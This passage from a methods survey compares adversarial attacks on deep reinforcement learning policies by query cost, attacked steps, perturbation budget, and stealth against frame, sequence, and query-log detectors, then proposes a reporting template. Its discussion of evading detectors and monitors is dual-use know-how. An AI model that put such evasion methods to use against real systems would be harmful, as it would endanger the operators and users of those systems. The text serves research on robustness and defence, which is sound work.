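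The table shows that the attacks' ranking depends on the measure used. Sun and colleagues' attacks need the fewest attacked steps, SimBA needs the least preparation, and SEBA and PA-AD make the fewest victim queries during the attack. Only Franzmeyer and colleagues measured how often a detector caught the attack, but they did not report the number of victim queries.

### Reruns on the same victims

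Some papers rerun older attacks to compare them with a new one, which at least keeps the victim the same. In all the examples below, the researchers were proposing the new attack themselves, so they had more reason to tune it than the older ones. A rerun by a group with no attack in the comparison would be more convincing.

Huang and colleagues used the same perturbation bound for every attack but let the number of queries vary. Which of two older attacks, MAD and PA-AD, did more damage depended on the set of tasks. MAD, which pushes the victim's action away from normal one step at a time, did more damage in all five MuJoCo tasks. In Cheetah Run, it cut the return to 29, compared with 147 for PA-AD. PA-AD did more damage in all three Atari games, and in Pong the score was −21 under PA-AD and 15 under MAD. Part of the reason may be that they had to adapt PA-AD for MuJoCo.

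*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reran eight attacks on four victims per game, first with white-box access and then through a surrogate. The table shows the scores of one victim, trained with the PPO algorithm, under the FGSM and PA-AD attacks.

| Game | No attack | FGSM, white-box | PA-AD, white-box | FGSM, black-box | PA-AD, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 427 | 41 | 66 | 130 | 100 |
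| Chopper Command | 3,843 | 469 | 579 | 2,307 | 988 |
| Pong | 21 | −20 | −10 | 20 | −16 |

Across these three games and all four victims, FGSM did more damage in 11 of the 12 white-box comparisons, and PA-AD did more in 11 of the 12 black-box ones. A few of the gaps are small, but most exceed the variation between runs. The paper also covers Seaquest, Qbert and Space Invaders, but this count excludes them because most of their black-box averages match the white-box ones to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

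A defence can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against an undefended Pong victim trained with TRPO, another standard algorithm, white-box FGSM reduced the score to −20.5 and PA-AD reduced it to −10.0. After training on attacked observations, the victim scored 18.8 under FGSM and −7.4 under PA-AD. The paper doesn't equalise the attacks' budgets, and its pictures of altered frames show perturbations of clearly different sizes.

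Franzmeyer and colleagues come closest to comparing attacks under one budget. Their constrained attack and SA-MDP had the same perturbation bound, were trained for the same four million environment steps and were tested against the same detector. At a bound of 0.2, SA-MDP did more damage, but this lead disappeared in all four tasks once detected episodes counted as zero.

This reversal depends on how fast the operator responds. Suppose an attacker still does a share f of the usual damage in an episode that raises an alarm. If D is the average damage without a response and d is the detection rate, then

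adjusted damage = D × (1 − d + d × f)

Franzmeyer and colleagues' adjustment sets f to zero. With their figures, SA-MDP regains the lead when f exceeds 65% in Pendulum, 67% in HalfCheetah and 69% in Hopper. In CartPole, f has to exceed 99%, which is plausible because the pole falls after about nine steps. They don't report when in an episode the alarms came, so we can't tell from their results whether f would be above or below these values for a real operator.

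They also adjusted the constrained attack's limit to the detector's sensitivity in each task. That gave their own attack an advantage, and an attacker who doesn't know the detector couldn't make that adjustment.

### Whether preparation should count

PA-AD needs the victim's gradients, so anyone able to use it already has the network and can query it in private. The 4 million preparatory victim queries that Huang and colleagues count against PA-AD therefore take only computing time. The 4 million environment steps may still be hard to collect without a simulator.

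What an attacker has to pay for therefore depends on what the attacker already owns:

| The attacker owns | SEBA | SimBA | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a simulator nor a copy of the victim | 800,000 victim queries and 160,000 real steps | 400 victim queries per attacked step | Not possible |
| A simulator | 800,000 victim queries | 400 victim queries per attacked step | Not possible |
| A copy of the victim | 160,000 real steps | Computing time | 4 million real steps |
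| Both | Computing time | Computing time | Computing time |

SEBA's advantage over PA-AD is largest in the third row, where SEBA needs 25 times fewer real steps. In the last row, the main remaining limit is the victim's deadline, which SimBA would probably miss.

The comparison also depends on how often the attacker can use the trained attack. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reports that its attack computes a perturbation for Pong in 1.6 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 for FGSM, and presents this as a gain in efficiency. But the attack is trained on 40,000 recorded episodes, a fifth of which come from running FGSM, so an attacker would have to run FGSM for 8,000 episodes before saving any time.

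But that preparation can serve several victims. In the black-box Pong test, the attacker trained on data from a surrogate and then attacked four victims, which lost by 16 to 19 points on average. Here, dividing the preparation by the number of episodes against only one victim would overstate the preparation per episode.

The number of episodes or queries also doesn't measure how useful they were. In Seaquest, an attack trained on 20,000 episodes in which FGSM had worked well cut one victim's score from 2,385 to 360. An attack trained on 20,000 episodes of mostly ineffective random attacks cut it only to 2,326.

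Published step counts for preparing an attack usually leave out tuning. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried three learning rates and two starting values for the penalty on departures from the dynamics. Training all six combinations in full would have taken 24 million environment steps instead of four million. Sun and colleagues ran their TORCS attack for 2,000 episodes at different alarm thresholds for predicted damage. Each episode lasted up to 400 steps, so this added as many as 800,000 environment steps. An attacker might have to repeat this tuning for each new victim.

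To settle the empirical part of this dispute, researchers could save each attack at several points during its preparation and test every saved version on the same victim. They could plot the victim's return against victim queries and, separately, against environment steps. They could then update the victim and measure how much more preparation each attack needs to do the same damage again. The closest published result is a curve in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*. On five robot tasks, the attack improved with more data up to about 30,000 episodes and gained little beyond 35,000. The paper has no such curve for the rival attacks. Even a full set of curves wouldn't show how many episodes an attacker wants to disrupt, because that depends on the attacker.

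### Whether few attacked steps mean few queries

SimBA makes 400 queries per attacked step, so attacking only two steps in an episode takes 800 queries. At that rate, SimBA would need 1,000 episodes to reach the 800,000 queries that SEBA makes in preparation, compared with two episodes if it attacked all 1,000 steps in each. But this calculation assumes that the attacker already knows which two steps to attack.

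With the cost of finding them included, the number of victim queries over E episodes is

P + E × (m × n + k × b)

Here P is the number of victim queries during preparation, m the number of steps the attacker examines per episode, n the number of queries per examined step, k the number of attacked steps, and b the number of queries per perturbation. The next table applies this to an attacker without a copy of the victim. Two rows show a hypothetical attack that combines SimBA with the forecasts of Sun and colleagues. The Breakout row uses the published attack of Qu and colleagues at its maximum of 400 queries per attacked frame.

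| How the attacker chooses the steps | Queries to choose | Queries to perturb | Episodes before SEBA needs fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows two steps in advance | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Forecast in Pong, two attacked steps | 134 | 800 | 857 |
| Entropy rule in Breakout, six attacked frames | 535 | 2,400 | 273 |
| Forecast in TORCS, one attacked step | about 25,800 | 400 | 31 |

The attack with the fewest attacked steps makes the most queries. In TORCS, 403 queries for each examined step add up to about 25,800 by the strike at step 64. In Pong, the attacker forecasts two steps and dictates both. The only victim queries are the two for the forecast without an attack, repeated over the roughly 67 steps of a point. (The Pong forecast predicts the game's memory instead of its images, and Sun and colleagues don't explain how the victim reads it, so the figure of two is approximate.)

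Planning more attacked steps can also multiply the queries. If the TORCS attacker dictated two of the three forecast steps instead of one, it would have to compare 200 × 200 sequences and predict one victim reaction for each. Examining a single step would then take about 40,000 queries.

The table leaves out the frames needed to build the forecast. At ten frames a second, recording 20 million frames takes 23 days of continuous driving. Once trained, the antagonist attack can choose its steps without the victim, but during training the victim has to act on each of 8 million frames. That requires at least 8 million queries, ten times as many as SEBA needs, so SEBA would make fewer queries from the first episode.

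It is also uncertain whether an attacker without Sun and colleagues' white-box access could force the chosen action. Huang and colleagues tested a version of SEBA designed to push one component of the victim's action into a chosen interval, a tenth of that component's range. It succeeded at 91% of steps in Walker Walk and 99% in Hopper Stand, compared with 37% and 77% for PGD, a white-box attack. At 91% per step, both steps of a two-step attack would succeed about 83% of the time if failures were independent.

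However, Huang and colleagues fixed the interval before training. An attacker who chooses the action during the episode might need ten generators to cover the whole range. If each required as many victim queries as the original, together they would require 8 million.

A decisive experiment would combine each way of choosing steps with each way of perturbing them, all on one victim. Researchers would let the attacker perturb one, two, five or all steps, and count every victim evaluation, including those at steps the attacker doesn't perturb. They would also need to test randomly chosen steps to tell whether an attack that succeeds with few steps does so because of good timing or a strong perturbation method.

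### Whether stealth belongs to the frame, the sequence or the probing

None of the three kinds of stealth measure in the table at the start of this section covers the queries an attacker makes while searching. SimBA has the second-lowest FID, yet it finds each altered image by sending the victim up to 400 slight variations of one frame. In the classifier tests by Eykholt and colleagues, the Blacklight monitor stopped most Square attacks after about 20 queries on average. A similar monitor might catch SimBA on the first frame it attacks, if the operator could keep the monitor from flagging ordinary video.

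The perfect attack of Franzmeyer and colleagues is the opposite case. It passes any sequence test and sends the victim no trial inputs, but it exceeds a tight perturbation bound.

Even two detectors that examine single frames can disagree. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tested EPS-AD, which compares statistical scores of suspect and natural images, and Layer Regression, which looks for uneven effects on the layers of a network. The table gives the share of altered Pong frames that each caught.

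| Attack | EPS-AD | Layer Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Skip (Kos and Song) | 74% | 54% |
| EDGE | 63% | 71% |
| PA-AD | 52% | 64% |
| The paper's own attack | 45% | 35% |

Of the three older attacks, Skip was the easiest for EPS-AD to catch and the hardest for Layer Regression. With 1,000 frames per attack, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives no false-alarm rates, so the detectors may also have flagged many clean frames.

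These figures allow a rough estimate of how much altering fewer frames helps an attack escape detection. Sun and colleagues perturb frames with the Carlini and Wagner method, as EDGE does. If their altered frames were as easy to catch as EDGE's and the checks were independent, an attack on one frame would escape 29% to 37% of the time, and an attack on two frames 8% to 14%. The paper's own attack is harder to catch in any one frame, but it alters every frame, so after ten frames it would have escaped only 0.3% to 1.3% of the time. Under a frame-by-frame check, altering fewer frames can therefore help more than making each alteration less visible.

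Checking the sequence of frames could rank the attacks differently, because an isolated altered frame stands out from its neighbours. Nobody has tested Sun and colleagues' attacks against the detector that Franzmeyer and colleagues used, or measured how much of SEBA's preparation a query monitor would detect.

An experiment on the half-cheetah robot could test all three kinds of stealth together. The operator would have one monitor for single observations, one for sequences and one for the query log, each set to raise the same number of false alarms per day of normal running. Researchers would run every attack from the beginning of its preparation and record which monitor raised the first alarm, when, and how much return the victim had lost by then. They would repeat the test with attackers who know the monitors, since Franzmeyer and colleagues' attack had that advantage. If the same attack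 did the most damage before an alarm under every monitor, it would hardly matter which definition of stealth researchers used. The results in Pong make that unlikely, because the ranking of attacks changed between two detectors of the same kind.

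## What a fair comparison of attacks has to report

Many comparisons between attacks on DRL policies fail because a paper leaves out one number, such as how many victim queries were used to train an attack or a detector's false-alarm rate. Comparisons of attacks on image classifiers have had the same problem, and some researchers have rerun large collections of those attacks under common rules. Their results show which omissions can change a ranking.

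### What reruns of image attacks found

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. A program wrapped around each victim counts every forward pass (which computes an output) and every backward pass (which computes a gradient), stops the attack after 2,000 passes, and keeps the best result so far. Many papers instead give each attack the same number of iterations, although one attack may need more passes per iteration than another.

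The same attack also gave very different results in different software. On a scale where 100% matches the best results of all the attacks combined, the original code for the APGD attack scored 90.9% on small images, while the version in one public library scored 26%. The library restarted the attack five times instead of once, which used up the passes. On larger images, the original code scored 36.2% and another library's version scored 95.9%, apparently because they used different loss functions. A new attack could therefore seem far better than APGD just because its inventors compared it with a weaker implementation.

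Comparisons can mislead just as badly when attacks have unequal access. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, re-examined an attack that used four surrogate models and needed an average of 1,242 queries. That attack had originally been compared with the Square attack, which needed 2,317 queries but used no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square the same surrogates. They first tried perturbations computed on the surrogates, then ran Square only on the images where these failed. This combination needed 117 queries on average and always succeeded, so access to surrogates explained the published advantage better than the new method did.

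*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) puts 29 query-based attacks and 30 attacks that rely on surrogates into one codebase and reports 14,950 evaluations. DRL researchers have started to build similar tools. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) combines three gradient attacks with seven defences and tests 192 configurations on a lunar-landing game and a highway simulator. Its metrics include average and worst-case returns, safety violations and the area under a curve of return against ε. None of the listed metrics counts queries or alarms, although one of the defences is a detector.

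*RoAd-RL* also shows why a paper has to define ε. For policies with discrete actions, ε limits the largest change to any single value, but for policies with continuous actions it limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squares). An observation in the highway task has 25 values, so changing each by ε gives a length of 5ε. The same ε therefore allows a perturbation up to five times as long against a discrete-action policy as against a continuous-action one.

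### Stating what the attacker can see and do

A paper should say whether each victim query reveals the action alone, the action probabilities or all the Q-values. Suya and colleagues report that, with 10,000 queries, the best attack that saw only a classifier's chosen label succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that saw the scores of all classes almost always succeeded. But their own attack, which also used the top label's score, mostly did worse than an existing attack that used only the label, so researchers should include baselines that need less access than the new attack.

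When the target is a policy, the paper must also report whether the attacker sees the rewards, which a deployed system may never compute, and whether the attacker can reset the environment. Suppose a random perturbation has a 10% chance of causing a crash from a certain state. An attacker on a real road gets one attempt, but an attacker who can return to that state for 20 attempts has an 88% chance of finding a perturbation that works, if the attempts are independent.

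Data and prior knowledge count as access too. Suya and colleagues classify attackers by how much data they start with and how closely it matches the victim's training data. If the victim is a car, for example, recordings of it are harder to get than recordings of a similar car. An attack paper should also report which sensors the attacker controls and whether the attacker knows the environment's dynamics, the defence and the detector.

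### Counting what the attack uses

A fair comparison needs to count victim queries, environment steps, offline data and attacked steps separately, because different attackers face limits on different ones. Huang and colleagues already separate most of these for SEBA. The comparison also needs to count flagged and unflagged victim queries separately, as Debenedetti and colleagues recommend.

Researchers could collect the counts automatically by wrapping the victim and the environment in a program like the one in *AttackBench*. The program would log every input, environment step and reset, and record whether each belonged to tuning, preparation or the attack. It should count each input in a call separately, because a single call can contain a batch of 128 images.

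Failed runs and tuning can easily take more queries than the number reported. Suppose one training run takes 100,000 victim queries, the researchers try ten settings once each, and one run in four with the best setting produces a working attack. Tuning then takes 1 million queries, and a working attack takes another 400,000 on average. A paper that counted only the successful run would report 100,000 queries instead of 1.4 million. Tuning queries should be reported separately because a later attacker may be able to reuse the settings on another victim. The researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as a working attack and include the queries they use to check whether an attack works.

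Unlike the attack itself, preparation has no fixed deadline, so it makes sense to compare attacks at that stage by total running time, as Suya and colleagues recommend. In one of their tests, an attack that did slightly worse than another after 100 iterations did better when both ran for 30 minutes, because it was nearly twice as fast.

During the attack, every perturbation has to arrive before the victim acts. An attack can miss this deadline on some steps even if its mean latency is below the limit. For example, if the mean is 15 milliseconds and the deadline is 20, but 5% of the perturbations arrive late, the victim receives about 50 clean observations in a 1,000-step episode, and those may include the critical ones. Researchers should therefore report the latency of the slowest 1% of steps as well as the mean, name the hardware, and keep the simulator running while the attacker computes.

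### Damage as a curve over budgets

Testing an attack at a single budget can hide the point where a larger budget stops increasing the damage. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) examines an attacker who gives the agent a false picture of how its environment works, and plots the damage against the budget, which limits the attacker's average cost. The damage rises until the budget reaches 0.711, then stays at about 44.3% of the highest value without an attack. A test only at a budget of 1 would have shown the same damage, but not that 0.711 was enough. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also varies the budget and gives 95% intervals from ten repetitions.

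Cinà and colleagues condense each curve into an optimality score. They plot a classifier's accuracy against ε and compare areas:

optimality = (A₀ − A_attack) / (A₀ − A_best)

A₀ is what the area would be if no attack succeeded. A_best is the area calculated from the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each image. If A₀ is 7.2, A_attack is 3.6 and A_best is 2.4, the score is (7.2 − 3.6)/(7.2 − 2.4), or 75%. The score can fall when the collection gains a stronger attack, so papers should report it with a date and a list of the attacks included.

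Returns in deep reinforcement learning vary by chance, so the lowest return from several attacks overstates what an attacker could achieve. If ten equally good attacks have normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 100 points, the lowest of ten returns, one from each attack, averages about 154 points below their common mean. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the best attack for each victim on one set of episodes and measuring its damage on another.

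An attack on a policy has several budgets: victim queries, environment steps, attacked steps and ε. Testing five values of each in every combination would take 625 tests, while changing one budget at a time from a single reference combination takes only 17. Changing one at a time misses interactions, such as a larger ε making up for fewer attacked steps, so a paper that claims such a trade-off should report a direct test of it.

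### Matching stealth before comparing damage

To compare damage fairly, researchers first have to adjust the attacks so that the same detector catches them equally often. They should choose the detector and set its threshold on clean episodes before running any attack.

A paper that reports a false-alarm rate should also state the length of observation it applies to. If a detector has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, it will flag 63% of clean 1,000-step episodes. Catching 65% of attacked episodes would then be almost worthless, because the detector flags clean episodes nearly as often. Verifying a low rate also takes many clean episodes. If a detector raises no false alarms in 3,000 clean episodes, researchers can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 0.1% per episode.

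Consider an invented comparison. Attack A removes 90% of the victim's return, and the detector flags 95% of its episodes. Attack B removes 40%, and the detector flags 5%. The detection-adjusted score of Franzmeyer and colleagues counts flagged episodes as zero. If damage is independent of detection, the scores are

A: 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%  B: 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%

The result depends on what happens after an alarm:

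| Response to an alarm | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 40% |
| The operator prevents half of the damage in flagged episodes | 47% | 39% |
| The operator prevents all of it | 4.5% | 38% |
| The operator prevents all of it, and the attacker also loses the equivalent of 20% of an episode's return | −14.5% | 37% |
| The operator prevents all of it and permanently blocks the attacker | 4.7% in total | 760% in total |

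The last row gives the total over all episodes until the first alarm. Attack B runs for an average of 19 episodes before an alarm and removes 7.6 episodes' worth of return, while A rarely completes one episode. If the operator can only limit damage in the flagged episode, A does more damage as long as the operator prevents less than about 60% of that damage.

These scores also assume that how much return the victim loses in an episode is independent of whether the detector catches the attack. If the victim loses only 20% of its return in the episodes where the detector misses attack A, A's adjusted score is 1% instead of 4.5%. Researchers should therefore calculate the score episode by episode and report when the first alarm came and how much return the victim had lost by then.

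Even when scores are calculated correctly, a difference between them may come from the attacks' settings rather than the methods. Suppose the researchers weaken attack A until the detector flags only 5% of its episodes, and the attack still removes 50% of the return. With flagged episodes counted as zero, A now scores 47.5% and beats B. Its earlier score of 4.5% was low because its setting was too strong for this detector.

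### Baselines and defended victims

Older attacks need the same tuning effort as the new one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues say the most important step towards reproducibility is to report all hyperparameters, implementation details and evaluation methods for both the baselines and the new work. Huang and colleagues say they tuned SEBA's baselines to their best-reported configurations, but those settings may not have suited the new tasks. It would be fairer to try the same number of settings for each method on a separate group of victims. The comparison should also include random perturbations, randomly chosen steps and simple combinations of known methods, since one such combination overturned the result that Suya and colleagues re-examined.

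Undefended agents are often too easy to attack for a test to show which attack is stronger. If three attacks all reduce a Pong agent's score to −21, the minimum, the test can't rank them by damage. Suya and colleagues found the same problem with standard image classifiers, where almost every attack succeeds if the perturbation bound is large enough. The attacks differed more clearly on harder targets.

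A comparison that includes a defence also has to report the defended victim's return without an attack, because Mohan, Kriegl and Schön found that some common defences do more harm than the attacks they are meant to stop. It also has to test an attacker who knows about the defence. The attacks in *RoAd-RL* use gradients of the policy alone, and smoothing, which averages the last three observations, consistently performed well against them. But if an attacker adds the same perturbation to three observations in a row, averaging leaves the perturbation unchanged.

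A single strong attack can miss weaknesses, as SA-RL and PA-AD each did. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tests its defended policies against a large and varied population of adaptive attackers, although this requires more computation.

### Separating victims, attackers and episodes

Chance affects DRL results to an unusual degree. Training starts from a random seed, a number that determines the random choices that follow. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes how Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm with ten seeds and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves could look as if they came from different algorithms. All the DRL papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

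Newer software has not removed this variation. *GzDRL* (2026) describes ten training runs on a simulated hovering task. The learning curves coincided for the five runs that shared a seed but spread widely for the five that used different seeds. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but it doesn't show that the result holds for other seeds.

A study of attacks has three main sources of chance. Victims trained with different seeds have different weaknesses, a learned attacker may find a weakness in one run and miss it in the next, and episodes vary even when both networks stay fixed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) examines this last kind of variation in Atari agents. If researchers test V victims, train K attackers against each and run E episodes for each pair, the variance of the average return is

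σ²_victim / V + σ²_attacker / (VK) + σ²_episode / (VKE)

Suppose the standard deviations are 100 points between victims, 60 between attackers and 150 between episodes. A study with one victim, one attacker and 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 117 points. A study with five victims, two attackers for each and 20 episodes per pair uses only 200 episodes, but its standard error is about 50 points. Treating the first study's 1,000 episodes as independent evidence about victims in general would give a standard error of 4.7 points, about 25 times too small.

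Researchers who only want to know how vulnerable one deployed policy is don't need to test other victims. They still need several attacker runs, and their conclusion applies only to that policy.

Papers that report averages don't always specify what varied between runs. Huang and colleagues average over ten random seeds but don't say in the main text what the seeds control. In the Hopper Stand task, the standard deviations for SEBA and MAD are both almost exactly three times the victim's mean return. If none of the ten returns is negative, the population standard deviation is three times the mean only when nine of them are zero. The difference between the attacks therefore probably comes from a single nonzero return for each, about 12.5 and 13.2. Reporting all ten returns would have made this clear.

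Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how unreliable small studies are. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from these runs and treated each sample as a separate study. They needed about 50 to 100 runs to estimate median scores with reasonable certainty, but most published results on this benchmark had used three or five. Their analysis also suggests that the published ranking of two algorithms should be reversed.

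Agarwal and colleagues recommend confidence intervals from a stratified bootstrap. Researchers randomly redraw the runs within each task, allowing repeats, and recalculate the overall score. They do this many times, and the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. Researchers comparing attacks should redraw whole victims first, then the attackers trained against them, then the episodes. Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals are too narrow with only three runs, so three victims are probably too few.

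Agarwal and colleagues also prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it with 2,000 bootstrap samples. The interquartile mean suits comparisons of learning algorithms, where one exceptional game can dominate an ordinary mean. For attacks, the extremes may matter more. If an attack ruins one victim's performance in five and leaves the others unharmed, the interquartile mean of the damage could be zero. Agarwal and colleagues' performance profile would reveal such an attack, because it shows the share of runs that exceed each score.

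Choosing the best run causes a similar problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers reported the highest score during training and others the final score, and that the gap between these two scores could be larger than the gap between algorithms. An attacker may reasonably train ten networks and use the best, but then every method in the comparison needs ten tries, and the reported query cost has to include all of them. Researchers should choose the best network using separate episodes from those used to report the results.

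Researchers can reduce the uncertainty in a comparison by running all attacks on the same victims from the same starting states. *RoAd-RL* generates its episode seeds by a fixed formula, which makes the starting states easy to reproduce. The confidence interval should then be for the difference between two attacks on each victim, since much of the variation between victims cancels out.

### A one-page template

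The right-hand column is an invented entry for attack B in the earlier comparison.

| Item | What to report | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task and victims | Environment, training method, number of training seeds, defences, return without an attack | Simulated driving; 5 seeds; tested with and without smoothing; returns of 820 and 850 |
| Access | Outputs, rewards, resets, sensors, knowledge of the defence and detector | Sees actions and rewards; no resets; alters the camera only; knows the defence but not the detector |
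| Perturbation | Bound and how the researchers measure it | 8/255, largest change to any pixel value |
| Attacked steps | Mean number and episode length | 60 of 1,000 |
| Victim queries before the attack | Per run, per working attack, for tuning; flagged queries | 100,000; 400,000; 1 million; 0.3% flagged |
| Environment steps before the attack | Same breakdown | Same numbers, one step per query |
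| Offline data | Amount and origin | None |
| Attack-time cost | Victim queries per step; mean time, slowest 1% and deadline; hardware | 0; 4 ms, 9 ms and 100 ms; one named graphics card |
| Detector | Name, inputs, threshold, false-alarm rate and observation length | Named sequence detector; threshold set in advance; 1% of clean 1,000-step episodes |
| Detection | Rate with interval; time of first alarm; damage before it | 5% (2% to 11%); median step 700; 25% of return |
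| Damage | Share of return removed at matched detection, with interval; curves over budgets | 40% (31% to 49%); 17 settings |
| Baselines | Versions, tuning trials, simple alternatives | 3 attacks, 10 settings each; random perturbations and random timing |
| Repetitions | Victims, attackers per victim, episodes per pair, failed runs | 5, 2 and 20; 30 of 40 training runs failed |
| Release | What is public and what the researchers withhold | Code and all returns public; trained attackers on request |

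Another group should be able to trace each entry to a particular run, but not every calculation has to match to the last digit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reproducibility as having a traceable experiment, a measured variance and conclusions that don't depend on a single hidden seed.

### What the template costs

The most obvious difficulty is computation. Comparing six learned attacks on five victims, and training two attackers for each pair, takes 60 training runs instead of six. Franzmeyer and colleagues needed 10 to 20 hours per run for their constrained attacks. At that rate, 60 runs would take 600 to 1,200 hours, not counting tuning and failed runs. Image-based tasks can take much longer. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five ordinary training runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

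Researchers can easily share or avoid some of this work. They can publish their trained victims, and they can get most of the preparation curve without extra runs by saving each attacker at several points during training. They can also test all attacks on a few victims first and add more victims only where the intervals overlap. For tests of robustness, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) divides a fixed number of queries among several image attacks to approximate the best result they could achieve together. A small group that can do only a few runs can still publish intervals wide enough to reflect the uncertainty.

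A neutral detector is harder to choose. A researcher whose attack produces smooth perturbations can choose a detector that detects flicker, and matching attacks on stealth will then favour that attack. Requiring everyone to use the same detector would prevent this, but attackers would soon learn to evade it. It is better to match attacks using a public detector, then compare them again using one that the attack's designers haven't seen. If the two detectors produce different rankings, the paper should report both instead of averaging them.

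Full reporting can also help real attackers. A trained attacker or a list of the states where a particular car is vulnerable might enable someone to carry out an attack, though knowing that it took 400,000 queries would not. For policies that exist only in simulators, publishing the code carries little risk and helps others find mistakes. Cinà and colleagues found programming errors in several attacks because they could inspect and run the code. For a deployed policy, the researchers should tell the operator first and publish the counts, curves and detection results without the trained attacker. Other researchers then can't check the result, so an independent group should rerun the attack under controlled access before anyone relies on its efficiency claim.
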